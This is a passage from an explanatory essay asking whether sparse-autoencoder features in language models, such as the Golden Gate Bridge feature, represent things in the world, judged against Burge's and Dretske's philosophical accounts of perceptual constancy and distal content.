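# Invariance across languages, spellings and images as a test of what network features represent

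## What a network feature is and what it might be about

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it will continue. It is a neural network, which means it consists of many simple numerical units arranged in successive layers. Inside such networks, researchers have found patterns of activity that each respond to one recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience or errors in computer code. They call these patterns features. Some features respond to their subject in different languages, spellings and wordings, and even in pictures.

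Perception shows a similar invariance, as when a coin looks round from many angles although its image in the eye changes with each one. Some philosophers, most notably Tyler Burge, take such constancy as the mark of a state that represents things in the world rather than its own stimulation. An invariance test applies this idea to networks by presenting one subject in different surface forms and recording whether the feature's response stays steady. Running or judging such a test requires knowing how researchers obtain a feature and what steps lead from a bridge in the world to a number inside a model.

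### From text to activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) splits "statistical relationship" into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". Because tokens depend on spelling, the Chinese name of the Golden Gate Bridge shares no tokens with the English one, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

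The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and successive layers update that vector using the tokens before it. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. The training texts contain hundreds of billions of words. The procedure never checks a prediction against anything outside the text, such as a bridge or a city.

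A layer's activations are the numbers it produces at one token. Williams uses the standard geometric picture, in which a layer with n units defines an n-dimensional space and its activations at a given moment are one point in that space. Words with similar meanings end up near each other, so "country", "town" and "city" might form one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" another. A direction in the space is a particular mixture of units, and we can measure how far any point lies along it.

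### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single units are poor objects of study because one unit often responds to several unrelated subjects. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks do, have two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes each feature as a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more features than units, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and each unit contributes to many of them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that a tool for separating the features therefore needs more outputs than the layer has units, with few of them active at once. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model.

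Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized model of the company Anthropic. They took activations from the middle of the model, where they expected abstract features. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the vector of the model's activations at one token, and W_i is a vector of the same length that the autoencoder learns for feature i. The product W_i · x multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points strongly in the direction of W_i. The autoencoder also learns the number b_i, which is added to this product and sets how large the product must be for the feature to fire. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If b_i is −3, a token on which W_i · x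 equals 5 gives the feature an activation of 2, so the feature fires. If W_i · x equals 1 instead, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the feature does not fire.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features that fired:

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

F is the number of features, d_i is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant vector. The reconstruction x̂ is thus a sum of feature directions weighted by their activations. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the activations, λ times the sum of f_i(x)‖d_i‖, where ‖d_i‖ is the length of d_i and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every x over thousands of features. The penalty includes ‖d_i‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise keep the penalty small by using tiny activations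 and very long directions.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A subject that the model encodes in the remaining variance, which is up to 35 per cent of the total, may have no feature in the autoencoder. Roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

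Other autoencoders enforce sparsity more directly. The one in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of AI systems that act in the physical world, has 2,048 features. At each step, it keeps the 64 strongest and sets the rest to zero. This matters for an invariance test, since a feature can drop to zero merely because 64 others responded more strongly.

An autoencoder does not label its features, so people read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and propose a description of what it responds to. Feature 31164353 of the 34-million autoencoder fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers call it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". The set of features is not fixed either. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss "feature splitting" in *Mechanistic Interpretability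 Needs Philosophy*: the same model yields fewer, coarser features or more, finer ones depending on the experimenters' choices, and the field has no principled basis for preferring one set. A test result therefore applies to one feature of one autoencoder, and a finer autoencoder might divide the bridge feature into several that behave differently.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is awkward because researchers use it in two senses. An online essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. In one, by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are mostly parts of a network, connected by weights. In the other, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, a feature is mostly something in the input that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

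Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. An autoencoder provides a candidate vehicle, a direction in activation space with a level of activity at each token. This direction may have no content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, remind machine-learning researchers that philosophers have long distinguished representation from correlation, and that a state which tracks something must also play the right kind of role in its system to count as representing anything.

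Philosophers have long disputed what gives a vehicle its content. Causal theories try to explain how thoughts can be about things by appealing to what causes them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Theories of Mental Content*). Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the main ideas into principles of information and principles of use. On an information principle, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, as certain neurons in the visual system do with edges at a particular angle. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats, for example, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. Chalmers adds that few philosophers expect either principle to suffice alone. An invariance test gathers informational evidence, because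 it varies the input and measures the response.

### The chain from a bridge to an activation

The information a state carries doesn't settle what it represents, because a state correlates with everything in the chain of causes leading to it. Landau and Keren, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, illustrate this with vision. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina's signals produce activity in the brain. That activity correlates with the dog, the reflected light and the image, and it is unclear why only one of them should be its content. Psychologists call the stimulation at the sense organ proximal and the object that causes it distal.

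For a model that receives only text, the chain is longer, and it runs through people. A bridge stands in San Francisco. Somebody sees it, or hears or reads about it, and writes a sentence. The sentence reaches the model as tokens, and the tokens cause an activation. The token sequence is the proximal end of this chain and the bridge the distal one, with a writer's mind and a written text in between. The bridge also comes in at two different times, because texts about it shaped the model's parameters during training, and a further text about it causes the activation now. (Claude 3 Sonnet is not a pure case: it also accepts images, and in the history of a photograph a camera stands where the writer would.)

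In vision, the object causes the present input. When a person looks at the bridge, the light reaching their eyes left it an instant ago, and if fog rolls in, the image on the retina changes at once. But someone who has never been to California can write a sentence about the bridge, and it would read the same if the bridge had collapsed last night. Williams counts this as a significant hurdle for any attempt to ground a model's content in indirect correlation. People constantly write about things that are absent, past, future, false or fictional, so the occurrence of a word is weak evidence that the thing is near the writer.

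This kind of distance does not obviously break the connection, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the prevailing view in the philosophy of language, on which people often refer to things they have never perceived, through historical chains of usage. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. The proof was Gödel's. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief fits Gödel. The name refers to Peano because of its history in Luke's community, and a model's training texts have the same sort of history. This argument makes it hard to dismiss the distal end of the chain just because the input is text. But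 Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim a decisive case even for the words that models produce. A direction in a middle layer is not a word and has no history of usage among speakers, so a defender of distal content for features has to supply some further link.

### What the bridge feature might represent

When the feature fires on the words "Golden Gate Bridge", it might represent the words themselves, as a detector for one familiar sequence of tokens.

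The feature might also represent a class of texts, for example passages in which San Francisco, fog and suspension cables are likely to come up. Such a feature would clearly be useful to a system trained to predict the next token. Williams shows how easily one could mistake it for something more. In an experiment by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, prompts that mentioned "violet", "turquoise" or "olive" produced activations whose similarities matched, to a modest degree, the similarities among the colours. The models may have represented the colours, or they may have exploited only patterns in how people use colour words. Those patterns also mirror the colours, so in the second case the match was a by-product.

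The feature might instead represent what people believe about the bridge. Because beliefs mostly match the facts, this is hard to distinguish from representing the bridge itself. Williams gives an example where the two differ. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but correctly predicts what people will write. Whether its answer counts as a success depends on what we take its task to be, which for Williams depends on how it was trained. Next-token prediction rewards likely continuations, while later training on human ratings can reward true ones.

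A feature might also be about the bridge itself, the steel structure at the far end of the chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the link from a representation to a thing in the world referential grounding, and the links among words relational grounding. They discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which a highly intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so intuitively its signals about coconuts connect only with other signals. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject this conclusion for some language models, particularly those further trained on human ratings. Chalmers calls the question of whether models represent words or the world "tricky", but thinks that they can represent at least the structure of the world beyond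 language.

An ordinary English sentence about the bridge can't be used to tell which of these readings is right, because the familiar words, the type of text, the common beliefs and the bridge all occur together. Varying the surface form separates some of them. Writing the name in Chinese characters changes every token but not the bridge, and describing the bridge without naming it has a similar effect within English. A feature that represents the token sequence should stop firing when that sequence is absent. A feature that represents something behind the words, such as the bridge, should keep firing, much as we still see the same coin when its image on the retina changes. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature fires on text in several other languages and on pictures. However, a Chinese encyclopedia entry on the bridge is much the same kind of text as the English entry,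 and its writers hold much the same beliefs.

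## What perceptual constancy is and why Burge ties it to objective representation

The idea that a steady response to changing input can indicate a thing in the world comes from the study of the senses. A coffee cup half in shadow looks one colour all over, although its shaded side sends much less light to the eye. A person's voice sounds, in one ordinary sense, as loud from across a room as from a metre away. Psychologists call this stability perceptual constancy, and Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* opens with examples like these.

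### Size constancy in numbers

The size of an object's image in the eye depends on its visual angle, which is the angle between the lines running from the eye to the object's two ends. For an object of height s at distance d, with its middle at eye level, the visual angle is:

θ = 2·arctan(s/2d)

Half the object's height and its distance from the eye form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, whose angle at the eye is half of θ. A person 1.8 m tall takes up about 20.4° at 5 m and 5.15° at 20 m, roughly a quarter as much. The two inputs are very different, yet the person doesn't seem to have shrunk to a quarter of their height.

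Objects of different sizes can also take up the same angle. A stool 0.45 m high takes up 5.15° at 5 m, the same as the person at 20 m. Solving the formula for s gives s = 2d·tan(θ/2), which is s = 0.09·d for this angle. The angle therefore fits infinitely many combinations of size and distance, including 0.45 m at 5 m, 0.9 m at 10 m, 1.8 m at 20 m and 3.6 m at 40 m. Psychologists call this an inverse problem, because the visual system has to work back from an effect to its cause. Burge calls it the underdetermination problem, because the input does not determine the cause.

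Size constancy requires a response that stays the same for the person at 5 m and at 20 m, whose visual angles differ, but changes between the person at 20 m and the stool at 5 m, whose visual angles are equal. A mechanism that gave "1.8 m" for every object would meet the first requirement but would not measure size.

The visual system can do better because its input contains more than an angle. Green, in *Structure Constancy*, lists context, shading, texture and motion among the cues that help it recover size and shape. Given a distance of 20 m, an angle of 5.15° yields a height of 1.8 m. If the cues lead the system to estimate the person's distance as 10 m instead, the same angle yields 0.9 m. The same process can thus produce both correct and mistaken results, which matters for Burge's argument.

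### From registration to representation

Living things can respond to their surroundings without perceiving them. Plants respond to light, and single-celled paramecia respond to chemicals in the water. Burge calls the states behind such responses sensory registration. His conditions for it, given in *Reply to Block* (Burge 2014), are that the states correlate with features of the environment, are caused by those features, and have the function of correlating with them.

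Our sense of temperature may be a case of registration. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, recounts the philosopher Kathleen Akins's argument that this sense responds to how heat or cold is affecting the body, rather than working like a thermometer. Its responses help an animal stay alive but are a poor record of how warm things are.

For Burge, perceptual representations have accuracy conditions by nature. A visual state that represents someone as 1.8 m tall is accurate if the person is that tall and inaccurate otherwise. Since we could assign accuracy conditions to almost anything, Burge's test is whether the best scientific explanation of a state needs to mention accuracy and error. In the lecture "Origins of Perception", which Barcellos (2026) translated in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, he grants that we could treat an organism's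 DNA as a more or less accurate representation of its body. But biologists can explain DNA just as well without describing it that way.

Burge thinks vision science passes this test. Since the work of Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, vision scientists have tried to explain how people perceive their surroundings correctly and when they suffer illusions. The theory is therefore partly about accuracy and error.

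Burge rejects the view, roughly that of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, that a state is accurate when it does its biological job. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why with an example. Suppose an animal's predator detector gives many false alarms, and the alarms happen to make the animal stronger and more agile. The alarms help it survive and reproduce, even though they are false. Because a state can be useful without being accurate, Burge concludes that neither usefulness nor accuracy defines the other.

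Constancy is part of how vision scientists explain perceptual accuracy and error. They look for what Burge calls formation principles, regular patterns by which the visual system moves from an ambiguous input to a state about one cause. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, give an example from the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and how much of it the surface reflects, so dim light may come from a white wall in shadow or a grey wall in the sun. By comparing surfaces, the visual system can work out which is lighter, but not what shade any of them is. Gilchrist proposes an anchoring rule, under which the surface that sends the most light to the eye looks white and the others look correspondingly darker. The rule gives good results in most scenes, but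 it makes a grey card look white when the card is the brightest thing in view.

Burge argues from perceptual constancy to representation. Different distal causes could produce the same input, yet the perceiver responds steadily to one distal attribute, such as a surface's shade or a person's height, while the input varies. To explain this, scientists must describe processes that lead from many different inputs to a state as of that attribute, and that go wrong in unusual surroundings. A description of the inputs alone would miss what the different cases have in common and the sense in which the illusions are mistakes. So the state has accuracy conditions that the explanation needs, which is what Burge means by representation. He uses "objectification" for separating what happens at the perceiver's own sensory surfaces from what those events indicate about the environment.

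The perceiver does not have to know any of this. The formation principles describe what the visual system does, much as Kepler's laws describe how the planets move without the planets representing those laws. Burge therefore disagrees with philosophers such as P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans, who thought that perceiving an object requires some grasp of the difference between the object and one's experience of it. He objects that, if this were so, infants and many animals could not perceive objects.

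Burge's statements differ on how strongly constancy is linked to perception. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote him as saying that constancies are "necessary and sufficient" for a perceptual system. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports from the same page that he calls them certainly sufficient and only conjectures that they are necessary. His critics have mostly targeted the sufficiency claim, which would let us infer a representation from an observed constancy. The claim has also made constancy a major topic in the philosophy of mind, as Schulte (2021) notes in *The nature of perceptual constancies*. Dretske and Schulte have also used constancy to say which of its causes a state represents, and Justin Garson has objected to Schulte's proposal.

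### Which steady responses Burge leaves out

Counting every steady response as a constancy would make the criterion far too broad. Ganson and colleagues point out that we can still pick out the juniper in a slightly diluted gin, and that a burning pain keeps its burning quality through small changes in intensity. They quote Burge's answer that "not all selectivity with respect to proximal stimulation marks a perceptual constancy".

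The olfactory system, for example, has the function of registering chemicals in the air at the nostrils. Like a filter, it may respond to the same chemical at different concentrations and ignore others, but it is still responding to the chemicals touching its receptors. On Burge's view, it does not have to recover a distal cause that its input underdetermines, so explaining smell does not require accuracy conditions.

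The same reasoning excludes sensory adaptation. When someone walks out of a cellar into sunlight, the receptors in the eye soon become less responsive, and their signal settles back towards its earlier level. Nothing in this process attributes a property to the objects in view, whereas lightness constancy separates a surface's own shade from the light falling on it.

A harder case is direction constancy, the ability to keep track of where things are while one's own eyes or body move. A fruit fly turns along with movement in the scene. Its own turning also moves the image across its eyes, and if the fly reacted to that as well, each turn would trigger another in the opposite direction. But its nervous system also has information about its motor commands. If the image moves 10° to the left while the fly turns 10° to the right, a simple subtraction shows that the scene has stayed still. The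 nervous system doesn't have to choose among rival causes of the image's movement, and Burge describes cases like this as "computation without representation".

Burge distinguishes processes that only clean up or combine the signals they receive from representational processes, which go beyond those signals to one of several possible causes. The size example counts as representational only if the distance cues leave some ambiguity, because a system that measured both angle and distance perfectly could calculate the height.

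The content of a state that passes the test also depends partly on things outside the perceiver. In *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke*, Burge (2014) lists perceptual anti-individualism first among the main contributions of his book. This is the view that the nature of a perceptual state depends in part on relations between the perceiver and the environment. A visual state represents size, rather than some mixture of size and distance, partly because size matters to the activities for which animals use their eyes, such as eating, finding their way and fleeing. We could not tell from a steady response alone which property it represents.

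### Weak and strong constancy

Burge defines constancies as capacities to represent a particular thing or an attribute "as the same" despite significant variation in proximal stimulation. Green notes that "as the same" can mean two things.

On the weak reading, constancy requires only that one represent the same property under both conditions. A visual system has weak constancy if it represents a person's height as 1.8 m both when the person is 5 m away and when they are 20 m away. It doesn't need to compare the two occasions.

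On the strong reading of constancy, one must also represent that the property is the same across cases. The viewer sees a person as keeping the same height while walking away, or sees a near and a far telephone pole as having the same height. This requires a capacity to represent a relation between things, which weak constancy does not. Weak constancy is like measuring two poles on different days and writing "8 m" each time without comparing the entries.

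Green's own example is a strong constancy. As a friend walks towards your café table, her limbs swing and her outline keeps changing, yet you see one bodily structure persisting. Green suggests that vision represents her as a set of parts with roughly fixed shapes, connected at joints that stay in place on those parts. To check that this does not come only from familiarity with human bodies, he turns to an experiment by Elan Barenholtz and Michael Tarr with unfamiliar shapes. They rotated one part of a shape by the same amount in two ways, either about its joint with the rest of the shape or about its far end, which moved the joint. The picture changed by about the same amount in both versions, so a difference in people's responses suggests that the structure matters, rather than the amount of change.

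The wording of Burge's book allows both the weak and the strong form of constancy. In *Reply to Block* he drops the words "as the same" and describes constancies as capacities to represent a given attribute or particular under a wide range of proximal stimulation. That description fits the weak form more naturally. His argument about underdetermination also seems to require only the weak form, since the puzzle is how varied inputs lead to a state about one distal property. Evidence for weak constancy does not establish the strong form, because a system can give two equal responses without ever representing that they are equal.

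### Whether perception really stays constant

Cohen objects to the textbook definition of constancy as stability in perceptual response across varying conditions. He argues that, taken literally, nothing fits this definition. When we look at a coffee cup partly in shadow, we see the shadow's edge, so our responses to the shaded and unshaded regions cannot be the same. Similarly, two telephone poles, one 100 m away and the other 1 m away, look the same size in one way, but we can easily tell the two views apart in a way that has to do with size.

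Experiments show that viewers can notice both how things look alike and how they look different when the light changes. Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves asked people to adjust a coloured patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. When told to match hue and saturation, people made large adjustments, as if the patches had looked quite different. When told to make the patch look as if it came from the same piece of paper, the same people made very small ones. Cohen concludes that nobody yet has a general account of which similarities, under which changes, amount to constancy.

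Burge's definition holds up better against this than the textbook one, because it requires that perception represent one attribute as the same but lets the rest of the response vary. Burge and Burge (2022) develop the point in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* with the example of a round dinner plate tilted away from the viewer. We perceive the plate as round and as tilted, and we are also aware of something elliptical about the view. On their account, vision represents the roundness and the tilt, which are distal properties, while the elliptical image on the retina affects the experience but is not itself perceived.

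Burge and Burge were answering an experiment by Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone. People had to tell an ellipse from a circle, and they took longer when the circle was tilted so that its image had the same proportions as the ellipse's. Morales and colleagues inferred that vision represents the elliptical "perspectival shape" of the circle as well as its real shape. Burge and Burge reply that the images still differed in shading and in whether an edge was visible, and that people may have been slower because those remaining cues are weaker. Accuracy also fell, from 98.5 to 94.6 per cent in the first experiment. Removing the remaining cues would not have solved this, because viewers could then not have told the two objects apart. The criticism shows that the slower responses don't settle whether vision represents perspectival shape, but it doesn't show that vision is free of proximal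 influence.

Better evidence of such influence comes from what psychologists call under-constancy. Suppose someone adjusts a rod standing 5 m away until it looks as tall as the 1.8 m person at 20 m. With perfect constancy the rod would end up 1.8 m long, and with a pure match of visual angles it would be 0.45 m. Under-constancy gives a length in between, say 1.5 m. Springle cites a review by V. R. Carlson which found that results depend on the question people are asked. When they report how big something looks, they tend to give its real size or less, and when they report how big it really is, they give its real size or more.

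Shape constancy is also incomplete. Green's *Hill on perceptual relativity and perceptual error* describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Johnston showed people cylinders at several distances and asked which had a circular cross-section. At about half a metre, a cylinder had to be squashed in depth to look circular. At about one metre, the judgments were nearly right, and at about two metres, the cylinder had to be stretched in depth.

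Christopher Hill takes findings like these to show that experience does not represent objective sizes and shapes at all. Green disagrees because people judge less exact properties much better. In a study by Flip Phillips and colleagues, people were poor at marking the nearest and farthest points of a bumpy surface but very good at marking its ridges and valleys. Green suggests that vision accurately represents abstract features of shape, along with exact properties that depend on the viewpoint. If he is right, people may have constancy for ridges even though they misjudge exact depth, so a claim that a response is constant should specify the property and the range of distances.

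### Whether constancy suffices for representation

Adams and Maher accept that constancy mechanisms respond to distal things, but they draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to deny that this makes the mechanisms' outputs representations. A mammal shivers when its core temperature falls, but shivering can misfire and occur when the temperature has not fallen. Burge counts shivering as a mere sensory response. Yet a constancy mechanism misfires in the same way, when something other than its normal cause sets it off. As Adams and Maher read Burge, the key difference is that the constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something further away, and they see no reason why distance should turn a misfire into an inaccuracy. They grant that the two responses differ in other ways, but doubt that those differences make one of them a representation.

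They argue that Burge's talk of separating reality from appearance does not help, because the image on the retina is as real as the table that casts it. Appealing to variation in the image does not help either, because a sphere has the same outline from every side and a cube does not, yet nobody would say that we represent cubes but only react to spheres.

The sphere is not a serious problem for Burge. Its image still shrinks as it moves away and changes with the light, and he attributes constancy to a capacity, not to each use of it. The comparison with shivering is harder to answer. Burge can say that vision scientists need the notion of accuracy to explain how people get sizes right or wrong, while physiologists can explain shivering by its causes and function. But this defence gives up the idea that responding to a distant thing through varied stimulation is enough by itself for objective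 representation. It depends entirely on the claim that constancy can't be explained without the notion of accuracy.

Adams and Maher also argue that a state is inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can correct its errors. If somebody says that a window should be shut, the window falls short of a norm but can do nothing about it, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can shut it. Constancy mechanisms keep producing under-constancy and cannot correct it, so on this view they represent by themselves only in a derivative sense, as a photocopy has content because the original does.

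Burge would probably call this too intellectual, since it could deny perception to any animal that cannot correct its senses. Adams and Maher anticipate this objection and offer vervet monkeys as a middle case. Adult vervets may punish infants that give an alarm call when there is no predator. If they do, the troop corrects errors even though no monkey has a theory of accuracy. Adams and Maher admit that the evidence for such training is uncertain. They also accept that constancy mechanisms may form part of a larger system that represents. The disagreement is therefore about whether constancy is enough on its own, and Burge still needs to show that a perception can be inaccurate even when it cannot be corrected.

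Ganson and colleagues object to Burge on the basis of psychology, the field he appeals to. Burge needs seeing how far away things are to count as perception, so he posits a distance constancy, which lets us see a red circle and a blue square as equally far away although they stimulate the eye differently. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists do not recognise such a constancy. Size constancy has to overcome a specific confusion between size and distance, and lightness constancy one between surface and illumination, but distance constancy has no such confusion to overcome. If Burge drops it, we have perception without constancy, so constancies are not necessary for perception. If he keeps it by counting any stability through varied input as a constancy, the gin and the burning pain count too, so constancies are not sufficient.

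They press the point with convergence, the turning inward of the eyes towards a near object. For a point straight ahead, the distance follows from the angle v between the two lines of sight and the separation e of the eyes:

d = e / (2·tan(v/2))

With eyes 6.4 cm apart and an angle of 3.67°, the point is 1 m away. The geometry determines the distance, so no formation principle has to choose among rival answers, yet Burge treats convergence as a paradigm of perception. He replies that the geometry does not guarantee that an object is at that point, and that abnormal stimulation can still produce illusions. That is true, but it concerns whether something is there, not how far away the point is. Ganson and colleagues seem to me to have the stronger argument, and excluding direction constancy therefore looks arbitrary, because it and convergence are both calculated from sufficient data.

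Following Dretske, Ganson and colleagues object last that the content of a perceptual state may not help explain behaviour. A thermostat turns on the heating because its metal strip bends, and it would do so whatever the bend indicated. Similarly, an animal with excellent size constancy might have a response to small objects that is fixed from birth. It would respond in the same way even if its visual state came to indicate something else, so, they argue, the state's content does not help explain the response. Burge answers that content helps explain how accurate and inaccurate perceptual states arise from stimulation, and that it can be needed for this even if it does not help explain what the animal then does. On this answer, constancy is evidence that content has the first role, but not that it helps explain behaviour.

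### What applies to perception only

Much of Burge's account depends on facts about the senses. Perception singles out particular things that are present and acting on the perceiver. A perception of a bridge is accurate only if the bridge causes it. A thought such as "cats are mammals" doesn't require a cat to be present, and Burge treats this freedom from context as a mark of concepts, which perception lacks.

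The range of properties is narrow as well. The visual system represents properties such as shape, colour, brightness and motion. Burge holds that representing something as a piano or a teacup draws on capacities beyond the perceptual system, and in *Reply to Block* he says that only concepts can represent an economic recession. Faces and facial expressions are intermediate cases that might belong to vision or to later processing, and he thinks no single test decides which. He is also talking about perceptual systems when he claims that the processes are automatic, relatively isolated from belief and largely shared across mammals, and when he uses basic animal activities to explain which properties these systems represent.

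The contrast between registering something and representing it accurately or inaccurately also applies outside perception. Beliefs have truth conditions, and Burge treats truth and perceptual accuracy as two types within one broader category. But he does not offer constancy as the criterion for beliefs. A person can believe, truly or falsely, that a recession has begun, although there is no perceptual constancy for recessions. Constancy marks the point at which representation first appears in the senses. Outside the senses, a state may represent without constancy, and Burge's argument from vision science does not settle whether a similar steadiness would be sufficient for representation there.

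## How constancy is used to say which cause a state represents

Burge uses constancy to decide whether a sensory state represents anything objective. Other philosophers assume that the state represents something and use constancy to work out which of its causes it represents. They ask, for example, why activity in a toad's brain represents a worm rather than the worm's image on the retina. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, or the distality problem. Fred Dretske and, later, Peter Schulte tried to solve it by pointing out that the same worm can produce the same brain activity through many different images.

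### Hearing the doorbell

Dretske's book of 1981, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, builds content out of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines this as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F when:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol is 1 given the reading and whatever the receiver already knows (k), but less than 1 given k alone.

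Dretske requires a probability of 1 so that information is preserved along a chain. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. A lower threshold would break this rule. If the threshold were 0.9 and each of two links had a probability of 0.91, the probability across both could be 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold.

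Under this rule, a signal has many contents. For example, when someone presses a doorbell, the button closes a circuit, the bell rings, and the sound moves a listener's eardrum. The listener's experience carries information about the button, the bell and the eardrum, but we say the listener hears the bell.

The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* describes how Dretske excludes the button. The experience carries information about the button only because the bell's ringing carries that information. If a short circuit makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door, the experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. Dretske concludes that it represents the bell in a primary way and the button only in a secondary way.

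The same reasoning gives the wrong result for the eardrum. The experience carries information about the bell only by way of the eardrum, so it would seem to represent the eardrum rather than the bell. Dretske responds by appealing to perceptual constancy. An experience that stays the same while the stimulation varies carries information about the object, not about any particular state of the receptors.

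Later in the book he contrasts beliefs with a voltmeter. A voltage can move the meter's pointer only through a current, the magnetic field it induces and the resulting turning force. The pointer's position therefore carries information about all of these. But a person can learn of Elmer's death by reading a newspaper, hearing it from a friend or being there, and nobody could tell which from the belief alone.

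### The common-cause argument

The argument can be stated in general terms. Suppose an object F can produce different stimuli, S1, S2 and S3, each of which is enough to produce an internal state R. Each path from F through a stimulus to R is a route.

R does not represent S1 in particular, because R also occurs when S2 is present and S1 is absent. The same goes for S2 and S3. If R represents one condition that is present on every route, that condition is either a property the stimuli share or F, which is further back and causes them all. Dretske claims in the *Précis* that in complex systems indefinitely many inputs can have the same cognitive outcome without sharing any identifiable physical property, apart from their relations to other things. They share the information they carry. Since the stimuli have no common property at the sensory surface, F is the only candidate left.

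The argument does not apply if there is only one route. Dretske discusses such a case in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) summarises. By then he had added biological function to his theory, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria are harmed by oxygen and contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud, where there is little of it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets may have the function of indicating only the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly, even though this seems to be a mistake about where the low-oxygen mud is.

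If the bacteria could also find the mud by sensing reduced light, an inner state R that either signal could produce would not represent the magnetic field in particular. But R might still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", so adding a second route does not settle what R represents. Philosophers call an either-or combination like this a disjunction, and on the disjunctive reading, R represents the whole list of stimuli that can produce it.

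Constancy does not rule out the disjunctive reading. In the discussion under the blog post on eardrums, the philosopher Dan Ryder grants that an object is a better candidate than any one pattern of receptor activity, but he sees no reason to prefer the object to the full list of patterns. R is a more reliable sign of the list than of the object, because in an illusion a pattern on the list is present and the object is not. We also cannot forbid disjunctive contents. Two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade, so a thought about jade seems to have a disjunctive content.

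### Learning new routes

Dretske answers the disjunctive reading by appealing to animals that can learn new routes to detecting the same thing. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates the idea with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, either of which produces a state R. At first, R's triggers can be listed as "snake-shaped image or rattle". The rat then learns that a certain smell also goes with snakes, and the smell begins to produce R too, so the list grows and may grow again. If R has had one function all along, it cannot have been to indicate the triggers on any of these lists, because each list fits only one stage of the rat's life, whereas indicating a snake fits every stage.

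Ryder doubts that R must have had one function all along. The rat always needs to avoid snakes, but R could keep serving this need while what it indicates changes. Learning does sometimes change what a concept is about, as when a student who has confused mass with weight learns to separate them. Ryder also points out that if learning only adds triggers, the longest list of triggers never changes. The blog's author had suggested that old triggers might drop out as well. But animals also drop triggers when they correct mistakes, and Ryder asks how to tell these corrections from other cases of dropping a trigger.

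Garson thinks Dretske should not have relied on a contrast between changing and unchanging contents. On theories of this type, a state's content follows from the function of a mechanism that the whole species shares. Kangaroo rats share a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not one for responding to an image, a rattle and one particular smell.

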